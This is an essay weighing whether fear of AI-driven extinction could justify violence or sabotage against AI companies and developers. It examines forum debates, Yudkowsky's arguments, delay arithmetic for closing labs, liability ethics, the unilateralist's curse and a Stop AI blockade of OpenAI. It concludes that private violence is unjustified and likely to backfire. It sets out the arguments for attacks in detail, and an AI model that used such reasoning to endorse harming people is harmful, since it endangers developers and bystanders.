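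If high stakes alone justified violence, hope for medical cures would justify it as readily as fear of extinction, and so would many ordinary political beliefs about war or abortion. According to Zvi, some enthusiasts argue that AI will cure disease and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that an investor had called for violence against him. Few people would accept this as a reason to stop talking about cures.

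Psychologically, belief seems to be only part of why people turn to violence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* compares earlier episodes of violence against technologies and finds a common pattern in which people saw a concentrated harm, thought the institutions that might redress it were closed to them, and could identify someone visible to blame. Dossier's question about what happens when lawful methods fail gives some reason to keep those methods open, but it doesn't make violence a sound choice for someone who has given up on them.

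### The forum debate of 2023

The same argument took place three years earlier on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. A participant asked why violence against AI companies, in which he included cyberattacks, was taboo among people whose worldview seemed to lead to it. He argued that if doom was certain, any act with a non-zero chance of success was worth trying.

Taken literally, this is incoherent, because if doom is certain, no act can prevent it. If there is some chance of survival, an act can reduce that chance as well as increase it. Another participant therefore asked where the remaining hope came from. If it came from international agreements, or from companies taking the danger more seriously, violence would put it at risk.

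Suppose someone puts humanity's chance of survival at 5%, with 4% depending on an agreement between governments and 1% on everything else. An attack that made the agreement a tenth less likely would lower the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points. To make up for that, it would have to increase the 1% chance by 40%, to 1.4%. The split is invented, but a pessimist considering a drastic act needs some view of how much survival depends on such an agreement.

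The questioner replied that violence could slow the companies down while governments negotiated, even if it didn't stop them. His opponent guessed that even a very successful cyberattack would delay the companies by about a week and set diplomacy back by years. They disagreed about the relative size of these two effects, and neither had any data.

Other participants defended the taboo by arguing that people who believe their own case is an exception are nearly always wrong and nearly always make things worse. A consequentialist can take this seriously, because confidence that an attack would help is poor evidence if most people who felt it have been mistaken. Someone also compared the fear of AI with ethical veganism. Many vegans regard factory farming as an enormous wrong, yet hardly anyone says that they must attack farmers. The questioner answered that extinction is worse than any other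 harm, but that does not show that violence would work.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) is probably the most detailed reply to the charge that fear of extinction implies violence. He accepts almost the strongest version of the critics' premise, that superintelligence would kill everyone, but argues that private violence could not prevent this.

He first argues that a ban must hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely as one built next door. Driving a company out of one city would not even save that city's jobs. He made the same point about foreign machines to the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres when they asked his opinion, and they later added a restriction on exporting AI chips.

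He also thinks the people and companies involved are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would dismiss him and appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If one company disappeared, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used, because Nvidia, the main supplier, cannot make enough to meet demand. Yudkowsky also says that if one scientist failed to make the next discovery, another would make a different one a few months later.

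He argues that stopping only part of AI research would save nobody. Preventing one coal plant from being built leaves the world slightly cooler than it would have been, so the benefit of climate campaigning grows roughly in line with the effort. Stopping 5% of AI research, by contrast, would only delay everyone's death slightly. The delay would be less than 5%, because a field does not slow down in proportion to the number of researchers it loses.

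Finally, he argues that desperation does not make a useless act useful. A parent whose child has terminal cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis. He suggests imagining a headline about his own arrest for attacking an AI company, and asking whether any reader would conclude that the attack had permanently prevented superintelligence.

*Taking political violence seriously* objects that the puppy analogy is poor because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas AI researchers build AI, and frightening them might conceivably slow the work. The objection is correct. The analogy shows that desperation doesn't make an act more useful, but it cannot show that the act is useless to begin with. Yudkowsky needs his claims about replaceability and partial success to show that. He also claims more than he needs to. As a commenter on his essay noted, violence could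 help a little and still be worse than the alternatives, and this weaker claim is enough for a consequentialist to reject it.

Critics have accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence because he wrote in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) that states should be willing to enforce a ban by airstrike. After the April attack, the engineer John Alioto argued in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira that this was violent rhetoric and had helped cause the attack. Shapira answered that he and others who fear extinction are not asking for lawless violence. Yudkowsky distinguishes force that comes from a few known sources under public rules, which people can foresee and avoid, from violence that can come from anyone. A Russian commenter replied that the authorities where he lives write laws so broad that everybody breaks them, so nobody can avoid the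 state's force. The distinction therefore depends on how a state behaves, but this does not help the case for private attacks, which nobody can foresee or avoid.

### Closing a laboratory by court order

Closing a laboratory slows AI progress less if rivals take over its work. Suppose a court closes a laboratory that does 20% of all frontier AI work, and 90% of that work moves to rivals. The other 10% is lost, so total frontier work falls by 2%. If progress is proportional to effort, a year's worth of progress then takes about seven days longer.

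In general, if the laboratory does a share *s* of the work and rivals take over a fraction *r* of it, the extra time in days is

$$365 \times \frac{s(1-r)}{1-s(1-r)}$$

These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured *r* for a leading AI company. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different delays.

| Assumption | Extra time for a year's progress |
|---|---|
| 90% of the work moves at once | 7 days |
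| Half of the work moves at once | 41 days |
| None of the work moves | 91 days |
| 90% moves, but only after three idle months | 24 days |
| 90% moves at once, and speed rises with the square root of effort | 4 days |

The fraction that moves to rivals has the largest effect. It could even exceed 100% if rivals raised extra money to fill the gap. At 110%, the closure would speed up the field, and a year's progress would take about seven days less than before.

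The calculation also treats all work as equal, which it may not be. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that if Google were winning the race, shutting its laboratory could gain months for legislation or safety research. The delay would be much shorter if other companies were close behind, or if Google's researchers took what they knew to their next employer.

This arithmetic is the same whether a judge or an attacker closes the laboratory. Its work may move elsewhere in either case, so replaceability counts against both. But courts and governments can lower *r* in ways a private attacker cannot. A court's reasoning may apply to rival companies too, and a legislature can turn a single ruling into a general rule. If every company in the country had to stop the same kind of work, the work could move only abroad, and *r* would fall. A treaty could reduce it further.

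A gain this small is also easy to lose. If an international agreement would halt dangerous work for ten years, an act that reduced the chance of that agreement by one in 500 would lose about seven days in expectation, which is as much as the court's closure gained over a year of progress. Campaigners considering a measure against a single company therefore need to ask how it would affect the chance of a general halt, even if they think that chance is small.

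### Delay and talent

Yudkowsky treats a short delay as worth almost nothing, since everyone still dies. A forum user writing as random developer also expects a superintelligence to escape human control, but he thinks a delay has value even if it saves nobody in the end. If everyone is going to die, he would rather it happened ten years later, because ten more years for 8 billion people come to 80 billion years of life. By the same calculation, a seven-day delay adds more than 150 million years of life.

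This is a real gap in Yudkowsky's argument, and it matters most to people who care mainly about those now alive. It gives weaker support to the case for violence, because violence could also hasten the catastrophe, and losing a week would be as bad as gaining one would be good. Delay is also less valuable if extinction is less certain, because AI might instead cure diseases, and some people would die waiting for the cures.

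Delay could also help by giving people time to find a solution. For a random developer, the value of that time depends on whether methods for aligning one model carry over to the next. Extra time for safety research is very valuable if they do, but otherwise the only benefit of delay is the extra years of life.

Talent may also not be entirely replaceable. Yudkowsky allows that a missing discovery might take a few months to replace, longer than the seven days in the example. That delay would hold up the whole field only if all other work depended on the discovery. He also mentions the researchers' enormous salaries, which suggest that employers do not regard them as interchangeable. A leading researcher's departure could therefore hurt a company, even though rivals would probably hire that person or pursue the same ideas.

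A group is also harder to replace than one person. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would carry on if they left. Each may be right that leaving alone would not stop the work. If most of them left together, too few people could replace them, which is why he called for the rest of the world to help the industry solve what he described as a collective action problem. Rules that bind everyone and coordinated resignations can work where a single resignation would not.

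### How violence might backfire

If violence did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, its consequences could not justify it, because it would do direct harm for no gain. Many people who fear extinction predict that violence would increase the risk. *You can't trust violence*, whose author had warned AI companies about a possible attacker the year before, predicts that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a security matter, making public oversight and international cooperation harder. Other writers add that companies would become more secretive. The evidence for these predictions is uneven.

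The evidence is strongest that violence discredits critics. Dossier and RealClearMarkets both used the April attack to discredit people who warn of extinction. Zvi reports that a White House official treated discussing the danger's implications as incitement to violence, and that another commentator said promoting the idea that AI could end humanity "has to stop". But he also traces such accusations to the 2023 TIME article, so some of these people would have been hostile without an attack.

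Zvi found an Instagram comment section full of people cheering the attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extinction. That is alarming, but it complicates the prediction that violence always makes a movement lose sympathy. Still, approval from strangers on Instagram does little to help campaigners win over legislators, who may react quite differently.

*You can't trust violence* cites the word "ecoterrorist" as an example of lasting stigma. A small number of environmentalists committed arson or drove spikes into trees, and the word made a largely peaceful movement seem more extreme than it was. The example shows that a label can outlive the acts behind it, but not how much environmental policy suffered. A separate radical group may also do less damage to the mainstream than campaigners fear.

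AI companies could plausibly become more secretive, and some indirect evidence supports this. Executives were already reconsidering how they talk about their products, and Anthropic was reportedly monitoring activists. Some writers expect companies to go much further by classifying research, canceling outside audits and treating worried employees as security risks, but this is conjecture so far.

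The prediction about states is even more speculative. It is that China's government, which does not tolerate private violence, would refuse to deal with any movement associated with it, making an agreement on AI impossible. But governments negotiate with other governments, and no state is known to have abandoned talks on AI because a campaigner carried out an attack. Yudkowsky's own example also counts against the prediction, since the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons because their leaders feared a nuclear war. If fear of the technology brings states together, the reputation of campaigners may matter less between governments than within each country, where it could affect whether leaders take the warning seriously.

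Some writers also expect frightened executives to work faster, in the hope that superior technology will protect them. Other executives might slow down or leave the industry. There is no good evidence for either reaction.

Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect violence to backfire. Some people who want faster AI development taunt its opponents for not being violent. He infers that these people must expect to gain from violence, since otherwise they would be afraid to provoke it. The inference is weak, because people also taunt for fun. One of the posts he quoted turned out to be a joke making the same point he was.

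A commenter on the essay who had reviewed research on protest was more cautious. He gave an 80% probability that violent protest does not work, but only 40% that it backfires. If he is right, a campaigner could not be confident that an attack would backfire, but would still have no good reason to expect it to help. Others in the discussion doubted that the studies could support even these estimates.

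### Why few people argue the other side

Nearly everyone who writes about this subject under their own name concludes that violence would fail. Some may say so because a person who argued that an attack would work could draw police attention, lose a job or embarrass the movement. One writer who listed the ways violence would backfire admitted that he had left out the best case for it because he feared being quoted out of context.

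Forum rules can have a similar effect. A policy proposed for LessWrong would have let moderators delete posts that advocated or even asked about violence against identifiable people. In *New censorship against hypothetical violence*, a user worried that the policy might cover a comic he had helped make about how the threat of a popular uprising keeps a democracy honest. He asked how identifiable the targets could be, and how hypothetical the violence had to be, for a post to be safe. Such a policy makes sense because a public forum is a bad place to test arguments for hurting someone, but it also makes agreement on the forum less informative.

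The research may have the same problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that scholars do not want to publish papers showing that violent protest works, and that successful movements conceal the violence in their past. Both are possible, although the second is hard to test because a lack of evidence for successful violence would count in its favour.

Zvi, who thinks violence is wrong whether or not it works, offers a more innocent explanation. He says people dwell on its ineffectiveness because that is less obvious than its wrongness. This emphasis leaves campaigners open to the objection that their restraint is merely strategic.

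The number of people who say that violence would fail is therefore weak evidence that it would, and their claim has to be judged on their reasons. Critics such as Dossier, by contrast, could argue, without recommending violence, that it would work. Their charge depends on that claim, yet Dossier does not explain how an attack on one company would keep the others from taking over its work.

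## Moral objections that do not depend on whether violence works

Campaigners who reject violence because it would fail are open to the complaint that they seem to have no objection to violence that succeeds. If a man said he had never poisoned his rich uncle because the police would catch him, that might be true, but his uncle would be wise to avoid him. The man ought to have a reason that concerns his uncle.

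This complaint can be made against Yudkowsky. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says there is no need for a "weird upsetting conversation" about unlawful acts that would supposedly save the world, because no such act would save it. Some readers asked whether he thought terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. According to a comment on the essay, he denied having said that it would be and pointed them to an older essay of his that defends a nearly absolute rule against murder. Other people in AI safety said that trying to kill Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but that saying so would not persuade anyone contemplating terrorism.

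A prediction of failure might still stop someone who has decided that murder is his duty and so has already set aside the usual objection to it. But that reason holds only as long as the prediction does. *You can't trust violence* argues mainly that terrorism would discredit the movement and bring crackdowns on dissent. If a survey showed that an attack had won campaigners sympathy, that argument would weaken, even though Altman would have just as much right not to be killed.

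### Rights and the lesser evil

Most people who reject consequentialism think that individuals have rights that limit what others may do to them, even for a good result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common ways of reconciling a killing with those rights. In a lesser-evil justification, the victim keeps the right not to be killed, but something more important outweighs it. The standard example is an engineer who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one workman. In a liability justification, the person killed has no right in the circumstances not to be killed, usually because he is attacking someone.

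The lesser-evil justification resembles the expected-value calculation, but it requires the good achieved to greatly exceed the harm, not just outweigh it. Killing one person would easily meet this standard if it were certain to save everyone. But the engineer knows where the trolley is going and what the switch does, whereas a private attacker could at most hope to reduce the probability of extinction very slightly, and might increase it.

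Many philosophers also think it is harder to justify harming someone as a means to a good end than harming him as a side effect. The workman's death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if he jumped clear. An attack meant to frighten researchers or shock the public uses its victim as a means, because his injury causes the fear or shock. This objection applies to most versions of the argument for violence. Companies can usually replace the people they lose, so fear and publicity are the main ways an attack might be thought to help.

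People have weaker rights over property than over their own bodies, so the objection to breaking a window is much less serious than the objection to injuring someone. *You can't trust violence* still counts attacks on property as violence. A fire meant to destroy a building can hurt the people inside. Owners may also use proportionate force to protect their property, so an attack on a building can turn into a fight.

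### Are AI developers liable?

Someone who believes that AI developers are about to kill everyone may reply that the developers have lost their moral protection from harm, as a gunman has. Whether this is right depends on what makes a person liable to defensive harm. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, says a person is liable to be killed if killing him would not wrong him. This is different from deserving to die, because liability gives no reason to harm someone when the harm is unnecessary.

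McMahan's best-known example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up. Some philosophers hold that only blameworthy people are liable to be killed, so the driver is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that he is liable, whether or not he is to blame, because he will otherwise violate the pedestrian's right not to be killed. McMahan also holds that the driver is liable, but because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others, which makes it fairer for him to bear the harm than for her. In McMahan's view, a man whose phone will set off a bomb because a villain has tampered with it is not liable, since he had no reason to think that making a call was dangerous.

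McMahan's critics think he makes the driver's liability depend too much on bad luck. They note that the pedestrian also chose to go out, knowing that cars sometimes crash. Jonathan Quong argues that the driver keeps his right not to be killed, because careful driving is a justified practice and the driver treats nobody as lacking rights. The dispute bears on any permitted but risky work. Burri proposes in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* that an activity counts as foreseeably risky if people may do it only while taking certain precautions. That description would fit building powerful AI systems.

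Unlike the man with the phone, AI developers cannot plead ignorance, because the warnings about extinction are public and some developers repeat them. A developer who thinks the danger is real and keeps working needs a justification. The usual one is that someone will build the technology anyway and humanity is safer if a careful company builds it first.

McMahan discusses a similar defence in the case of an ambulance driver who loses control on her way to an accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. He doubts that her good purpose protects her from liability, because she is still about to kill an innocent person and he sees no principled place to draw a line between her and someone taking a sick dog to the vet. On his account, then, AI developers' good intentions would not be enough to protect them from liability.

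However, McMahan also holds that a person who acts with objective justification is not liable, so a developer whose work really did lower the total risk would not be liable. He imagines a pilot in a just war who bombs a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill some civilians nearby. If the raid is justified, the pilot is not liable. McMahan does allow the civilians to shoot the pilot down in self-defence, but this would not justify killing the developer, even though superintelligence would threaten everyone. Shooting the pilot down protects the civilians, whereas killing a developer who was lowering the risk would leave everyone in more danger.

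Liability therefore depends on whether a particular developer is raising or lowering the risk, and nobody can establish this with much confidence. An attacker who guesses wrong becomes an unjust threat himself. McMahan describes a frightened resident who mistakes a stranded motorist for the motorist's twin brother, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. Even if the mistake is reasonable, the motorist is morally permitted to defend himself. Someone who attacks a developer risks the same kind of mistake, and a developer's effect on the risk is much more complicated to judge than a stranger's identity.

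Bloggers have debated the developers' defence in terms of "deontological bars", fixed rules that nobody may break, even for good results. In *What Deontological Bars?* Scott Alexander asks whether such a rule forbids supporting the least dangerous AI company. He mentions an online poll about taking a job as a concentration camp guard while expecting to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would make the prisoners better off but still looks forbidden. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* replies that supporting a company breaks such a rule only if the supporter believes the company is likely to do great harm. A critic who thinks the supporter is mistaken should say that instead of invoking the rule. The reply seems right about blame. It also points to a difference between the two cases, since a guard knows what happens in the camp, while developers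 and their critics disagree about what the work will lead to.

Developers who argue that someone else would do their work if they stopped have a weaker defence than many of them suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man holding his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, when 100 litres would be enough to drown her. No single helper makes any difference to whether she drowns, yet it seems that she may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. So a contributor isn't innocent just because someone else would have done the same thing. But in this example, killing a helper frees the victim. If it only removed one litre, she would still drown in the other 109, and the helper's death would achieve nothing.

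### Necessity and proportionality

Defence must be proportionate even against a liable attacker, so nobody may kill a person to avoid a slap. Harm to people who are not liable must meet a much stricter test, which matters in an attack on a home or an office, where relatives, guards and cleaners may be present. Proportionality would do less to protect a liable developer, because almost any harm to one person is small compared with the death of everyone.

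Defence must also be necessary, so a defender has to choose the least harmful option that has a good enough chance of working. Killing an attacker is probably necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, but probably not if breaking his arm has a 70% chance. Harm to bystanders counts for more than harm to the attacker. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break the attacker's arm rather than choose an option that does less total harm but injures a bystander.

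Some philosophers now compare killing an attacker with a wider range of options, including saving someone else. Imagine a rescuer who can save one victim by killing her attacker or a different victim by making a loud noise, but has no time to do both. Killing is necessary to save the first victim, but the rescuer could save a life without it. If this is the right comparison, then even if nothing milder would stop a particular company, someone who wants to use violence to prevent extinction must show that no peaceful use of his time, such as campaigning for a treaty or working on safety research, would protect as many people.

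A defender who throws away a less harmful option also has a weaker claim to necessity. A man who destroys his Taser while being attacked, then kills his attacker with a gun because he has no other weapon left, probably cannot justify the killing as necessary. Similarly, people whose violence made legislators stop listening to peaceful campaigners could not justify more violence by pointing out that peaceful campaigning had failed.

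The necessity requirement also partly answers the complaint about strategic restraint. On McMahan's view, a person is liable only to harm that is needed to avert the threat. If attacking a developer would not prevent a catastrophe, the developer keeps the right not to be attacked, and the attack wrongs him. Saying that the attack would not work is therefore part of the moral case on the victim's behalf, as well as a prediction about the movement's prospects. Other philosophers think liability depends only on what the person posing the threat has done. They can still say that useless harm is wrong, but find it harder to explain why it wrongs the person who suffers it.

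Some arguments for violence also do not depend on whether it works. A man surrounded by killers, with two bullets left and no hope of survival, seems to be allowed to shoot. Some philosophers say that he defends his honour, others that he protests against the wrong done to him. Compact cites Frantz Fanon's view that violence restored agency to colonised people, whatever its immediate effects. Someone who felt helpless before the AI companies might reason similarly. But the surrounded man knows that the people he shoots are trying to murder him. A frightened person's need to feel less powerless does not give him the right to kill a developer whose liability is in doubt.

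### Imminence

The law of self-defence usually requires that an attack be imminent as well as unlawful. No one can say when a superintelligence would exist, so someone who attacked an AI developer would almost certainly fail the imminence requirement. Some legal scholars want to abolish that requirement. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that if force is the only way to prevent an attack, the victim should not have to wait until the attack is about to happen. This argument is persuasive when, for example, a captor plans to kill his hostage next week and her only chance to overpower him is today.

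Usually, though, there is time to prevent the harm in other ways. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four safeguards, including a ban on the technology. If each had a 50% chance of working, catastrophe would be avoided 15 times out of 16, and in those cases the person attacked would not have been about to kill anyone.

A low probability of harm does not by itself rule out defensive force. If a man pointed a revolver with one bullet in 16 chambers at a stranger and began to pull the trigger, most people would let the stranger defend herself. Critics of AI companies can fairly ask why anyone should be allowed to take such a chance with everybody's life. But in the gunman's case, no one disputes what a revolver does, the stranger has no time to call the police, and stopping him ends the danger. The legal theorist Larry Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that all self-defence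 is pre-emptive, and complains that philosophers have hardly discussed how probable an attack must be before someone may respond. Anyone who dropped the requirement that an attack be imminent would still have to settle how probable it must be and whether force is necessary.

The moral objection to private violence has to rest more on liability and necessity than on the fact that most people have not asked anyone to defend them by force. If five people are being beaten and four refuse help, a rescuer may still protect the fifth. Similarly, if billions of lives are at risk, the people who would accept such help might well be numerous enough to make it proportionate.

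### Why a consequentialist might keep the rule

Consequentialists do not accept rights as a prior limit on action, but they can support rules that are almost as strict. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker argues that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose acceptance by nearly everyone in each new generation would have the best expected results. A rule that let people kill whenever they thought it would prevent a disaster would do badly by this test, because anyone with strong enough views could invoke it for any cause.

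J. J. C. Smart, an act consequentialist, thought that someone who cares about results should break a rule when doing so would really have better results, and he called obeying it anyway "rule worship". R. M. Hare offered a reply to this objection in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the critical level, people with enough time and information compare consequences and decide which principles to live by. At the intuitive level, they follow those principles and feel horror at the thought of breaking them, because under pressure they reason badly and make exceptions for themselves. A person who follows a rule against murder for Hare's reasons still cares about results, but she expects them to be worse if she reconsiders the rule whenever she is frightened.

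Yudkowsky gives a psychological version of the argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to exploit power once they had it, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If he is right, the feeling that seizing power would help everybody is poor evidence that it would. He therefore defends a rule against murder even for the group's benefit, because the group is better off with such a rule. He warns against wording the rule to forbid murder only when it *seems* to benefit the group, since people would answer that in their own case the benefit was real.

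He does not think that murder is wrong apart from its consequences. He accepts that it could be right to kill one innocent person to save five if the facts were certain, and he would not impose the rule on a society of AIs that made well-calibrated judgements. So his answer to the people who asked about practical terrorism is still consequentialist, but it depends on how people reason in general, not on a forecast about AI companies. It will not satisfy someone who thinks the victim's rights should come first.

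The evolutionary story is conjecture, and it fits an ambitious revolutionary better than an attacker who expects to spend his life in prison. But anger and relief from helplessness can also bias his judgment. The same suspicion applies to developers, who stand to gain money and fame from believing that the world is safer if they build superintelligence first.

The rule can be justified even if some of the people who want to break it are right. Suppose that one in 20 of the people who become convinced that a killing would prevent a catastrophe is right. Letting all 20 act makes sense only if the one success does more good than the 19 mistakes do harm. Scott Alexander adds that even someone who can foresee the results should hold back, because far more people think they have this ability than do. A society cannot exempt brilliant forecasters without other people claiming the exemption too.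 The rule therefore requires the rare person who is right to let a preventable harm happen, and a consequentialist has to argue that the rule's benefits outweigh that harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

Violence may need a special rule even if hardly anyone approves of it, because when many people can each act alone, the one who most overrates the act is the most likely to do it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a harmful initiative can therefore go ahead too often, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because he valued the item more highly than everyone else did.

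Suppose that *n* people independently consider a harmful act and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it. The chance that a given person refrains is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one person acts is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 100 people and a 1% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

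| People who could act | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 0.1% of the time | Each errs 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

For a group of 100 people to have only a 1% chance that any of them makes a mistake, each person could be wrong at most once in 10,000 judgements. Few people can judge an attack's political effects so reliably. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent, but people who read the same websites may make the same mistakes. If all 100 always made the same judgement, each could be wrong up to 1% of the time, and if they partly agreed, the limit would fall between these two rates.

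*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that people who understand the problem can largely avoid it. One way is to treat other people's restraint as evidence. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of approving an act if it is good and a 1% chance if it is bad, and that good and bad seem equally likely beforehand. Someone who approves of the act, but knows that 99 others have considered it and declined, should put the chance that it is good at about one in 1,250. In real life the evidence would be weaker, since many people refrain from violence because they fear prison or find it repugnant, whatever they think of its results.

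Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this pessimism about acting alone, with some justification, since whistleblowers and inventors often do good against the wishes of most of their colleagues. But a whistleblower gives other people information and lets them decide what to do with it, whereas a killer decides for them, and nobody can undo the killing if he was wrong. A blockade also goes ahead without general agreement, but the people it obstructs can return to work the next day.

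The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. If ten companies each judged whether a dangerous system was safe enough to build, the most optimistic would build it first, and its optimism might be mistaken. Critics have good reason to object to this. It is also a reason for a rule that applies to everyone, because an attacker who acts on his own estimate of the danger makes the same error he accuses the companies of making.

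### Tiny probabilities of vast value

A determined believer could admit all this and still argue that a tiny chance of saving the world is worth taking. If 10^58 people could live in the future, a one in 10^40 chance of securing their existence would be worth 10^18 lives in expectation. That is more than 100 million times the present population, so this reasoning could make almost any crime a duty.

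Nick Bostrom made fun of such reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger keeps increasing the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

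The tiny probability here is the chance that one person's attack would make the difference, not the 5% chance of extinction from AI. Small probabilities can be a good reason to act. People wear seat belts, for example, because accident records show roughly how large the risk is and that belts reduce it. There is no such evidence that an attack would be more likely to prevent extinction than to hasten it, and certainly none precise to one part in 10^40. Since an attack could as easily raise the risk of extinction as lower it, multiplying its effect by an enormous value gives no reason to act.

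Some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. Such a threshold would defeat the attacker's argument, but it would also count against writing to a legislator or joining a march, since one letter or one marcher is very unlikely to change the outcome. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory either sometimes requires giving up a sure benefit for a minute chance of an enormous one, sometimes requires turning down an enormous possible gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, or ranks options inconsistently.

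People can decide about violence without solving Pascal's mugging, the thought experiment in which Pascal is asked to hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of a vast reward. Pascal risks his own money and a hunger striker risks her own health, but an attacker risks someone else's life on a chance that he cannot estimate.

### Tyranny, supreme emergency and certain disaster

Few people think that private violence is always wrong, and many admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what people should do when the law refuses to act and the companies can outspend almost any other lobby. Another cited the English Civil War, arguing that Parliament was justified in using force against Charles I because it was loyal to norms that he was violating, not because of its official standing.

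The comparison shows that the state is not always the side using force lawfully. To apply it here, someone would have to show that AI companies or their allies had closed the peaceful routes to change, not just that campaigners were losing. California has taken OpenAI to court, and voters can still replace legislators who side with the industry. Parliament could also claim to represent a large part of the country, whereas a lone attacker represents nobody. A third commenter distinguished declaring and defending an independent government, as the American revolutionaries did, from using violence to force an existing government to adopt a policy. An attack intended to bring about a ban on AI is the second kind.

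Scott Alexander considers a related exception, that perhaps people may break a rule their enemies are already breaking at their expense. For example, a country should not disband its army while its neighbours keep theirs, even though universal disarmament would be good. He worries that impatient people will always find signs that a rule has collapsed, and he doesn't think recent attempts to assassinate President Trump entitle anybody to retaliate. AI companies have not been killing their critics, so campaigners who refrain from killing are not at a disadvantage.

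The political philosopher Michael Walzer defends an even larger exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a political community may attack innocent people in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and must threaten something as terrible as enslavement or massacre, and the community must have no other way to resist. His example is Britain's bombing of German cities when Britain was fighting Nazi Germany almost alone. He thinks the bombing stopped being justified once Britain had other means of winning, but it continued, and most of the civilian deaths came after that point.

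Human extinction would certainly be terrible enough to meet Walzer's condition on the severity of the danger, but his other conditions are much harder to meet because the date of the danger is unknown and peaceful measures remain available. He also reserves the exception for communities. In his view, an individual whose life is in danger may fight his attacker but may not kill innocent people to save himself. The argument might therefore support, at most, force by governments.

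His example also shows how easily desperate people can overrate a drastic measure. In August 1941, a British government report found that only about one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The raids were killing civilians while achieving far less than Britain's leaders had supposed.

The remaining reply is that every sensible rule has an exception for cases where disaster is certain. Many defenders of rights accept this, and Hooker includes a rule that people should prevent disasters even if they must break other rules. Suppose a technician is about to switch on a machine that will kill everyone, no one else can operate it, and a bystander can stop him only by force. Very few moral theories would forbid the bystander from using force.

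An attack on an AI developer would fit this exception only if the attacker knew that catastrophe was almost certain without the attack, that the attack would almost certainly prevent it, and that nothing milder would. Someone with evidence that clear could also show it to other people, including the police. Institutions sometimes ignore good evidence, so failing to persuade them would not prove the attacker wrong. But the exception requires near certainty, which seems hard to reach about a machine that does not yet exist when well-informed people have heard the same evidence and disagree.

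## Blockades, hunger strikes and resignations at AI companies

Blocking an office door by sitting in front of it needs far less justification than attacking the people inside, because if the protester is wrong about AI, the police can carry her away and the staff can go back to work. She still needs some reason to think the blockade will help, and an answer to the objection that she could have written to her legislator instead. A 2026 criminal trial in San Francisco raised both points.

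### The blockade of OpenAI's offices

The defendant was an organiser for Stop AI, which had warned OpenAI about one of the group's own founders. Stop AI's interim leader calls the group nonviolent and says it wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). On 22 February 2025 members of the group put a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors, locked it and sat down. One of them claimed a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to people's lives, KQED reported.

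OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

The blockade can hardly have disrupted OpenAI's work, because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so any benefit had to come from publicity. The defendants admitted the acts and told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness, not to prove their innocence.

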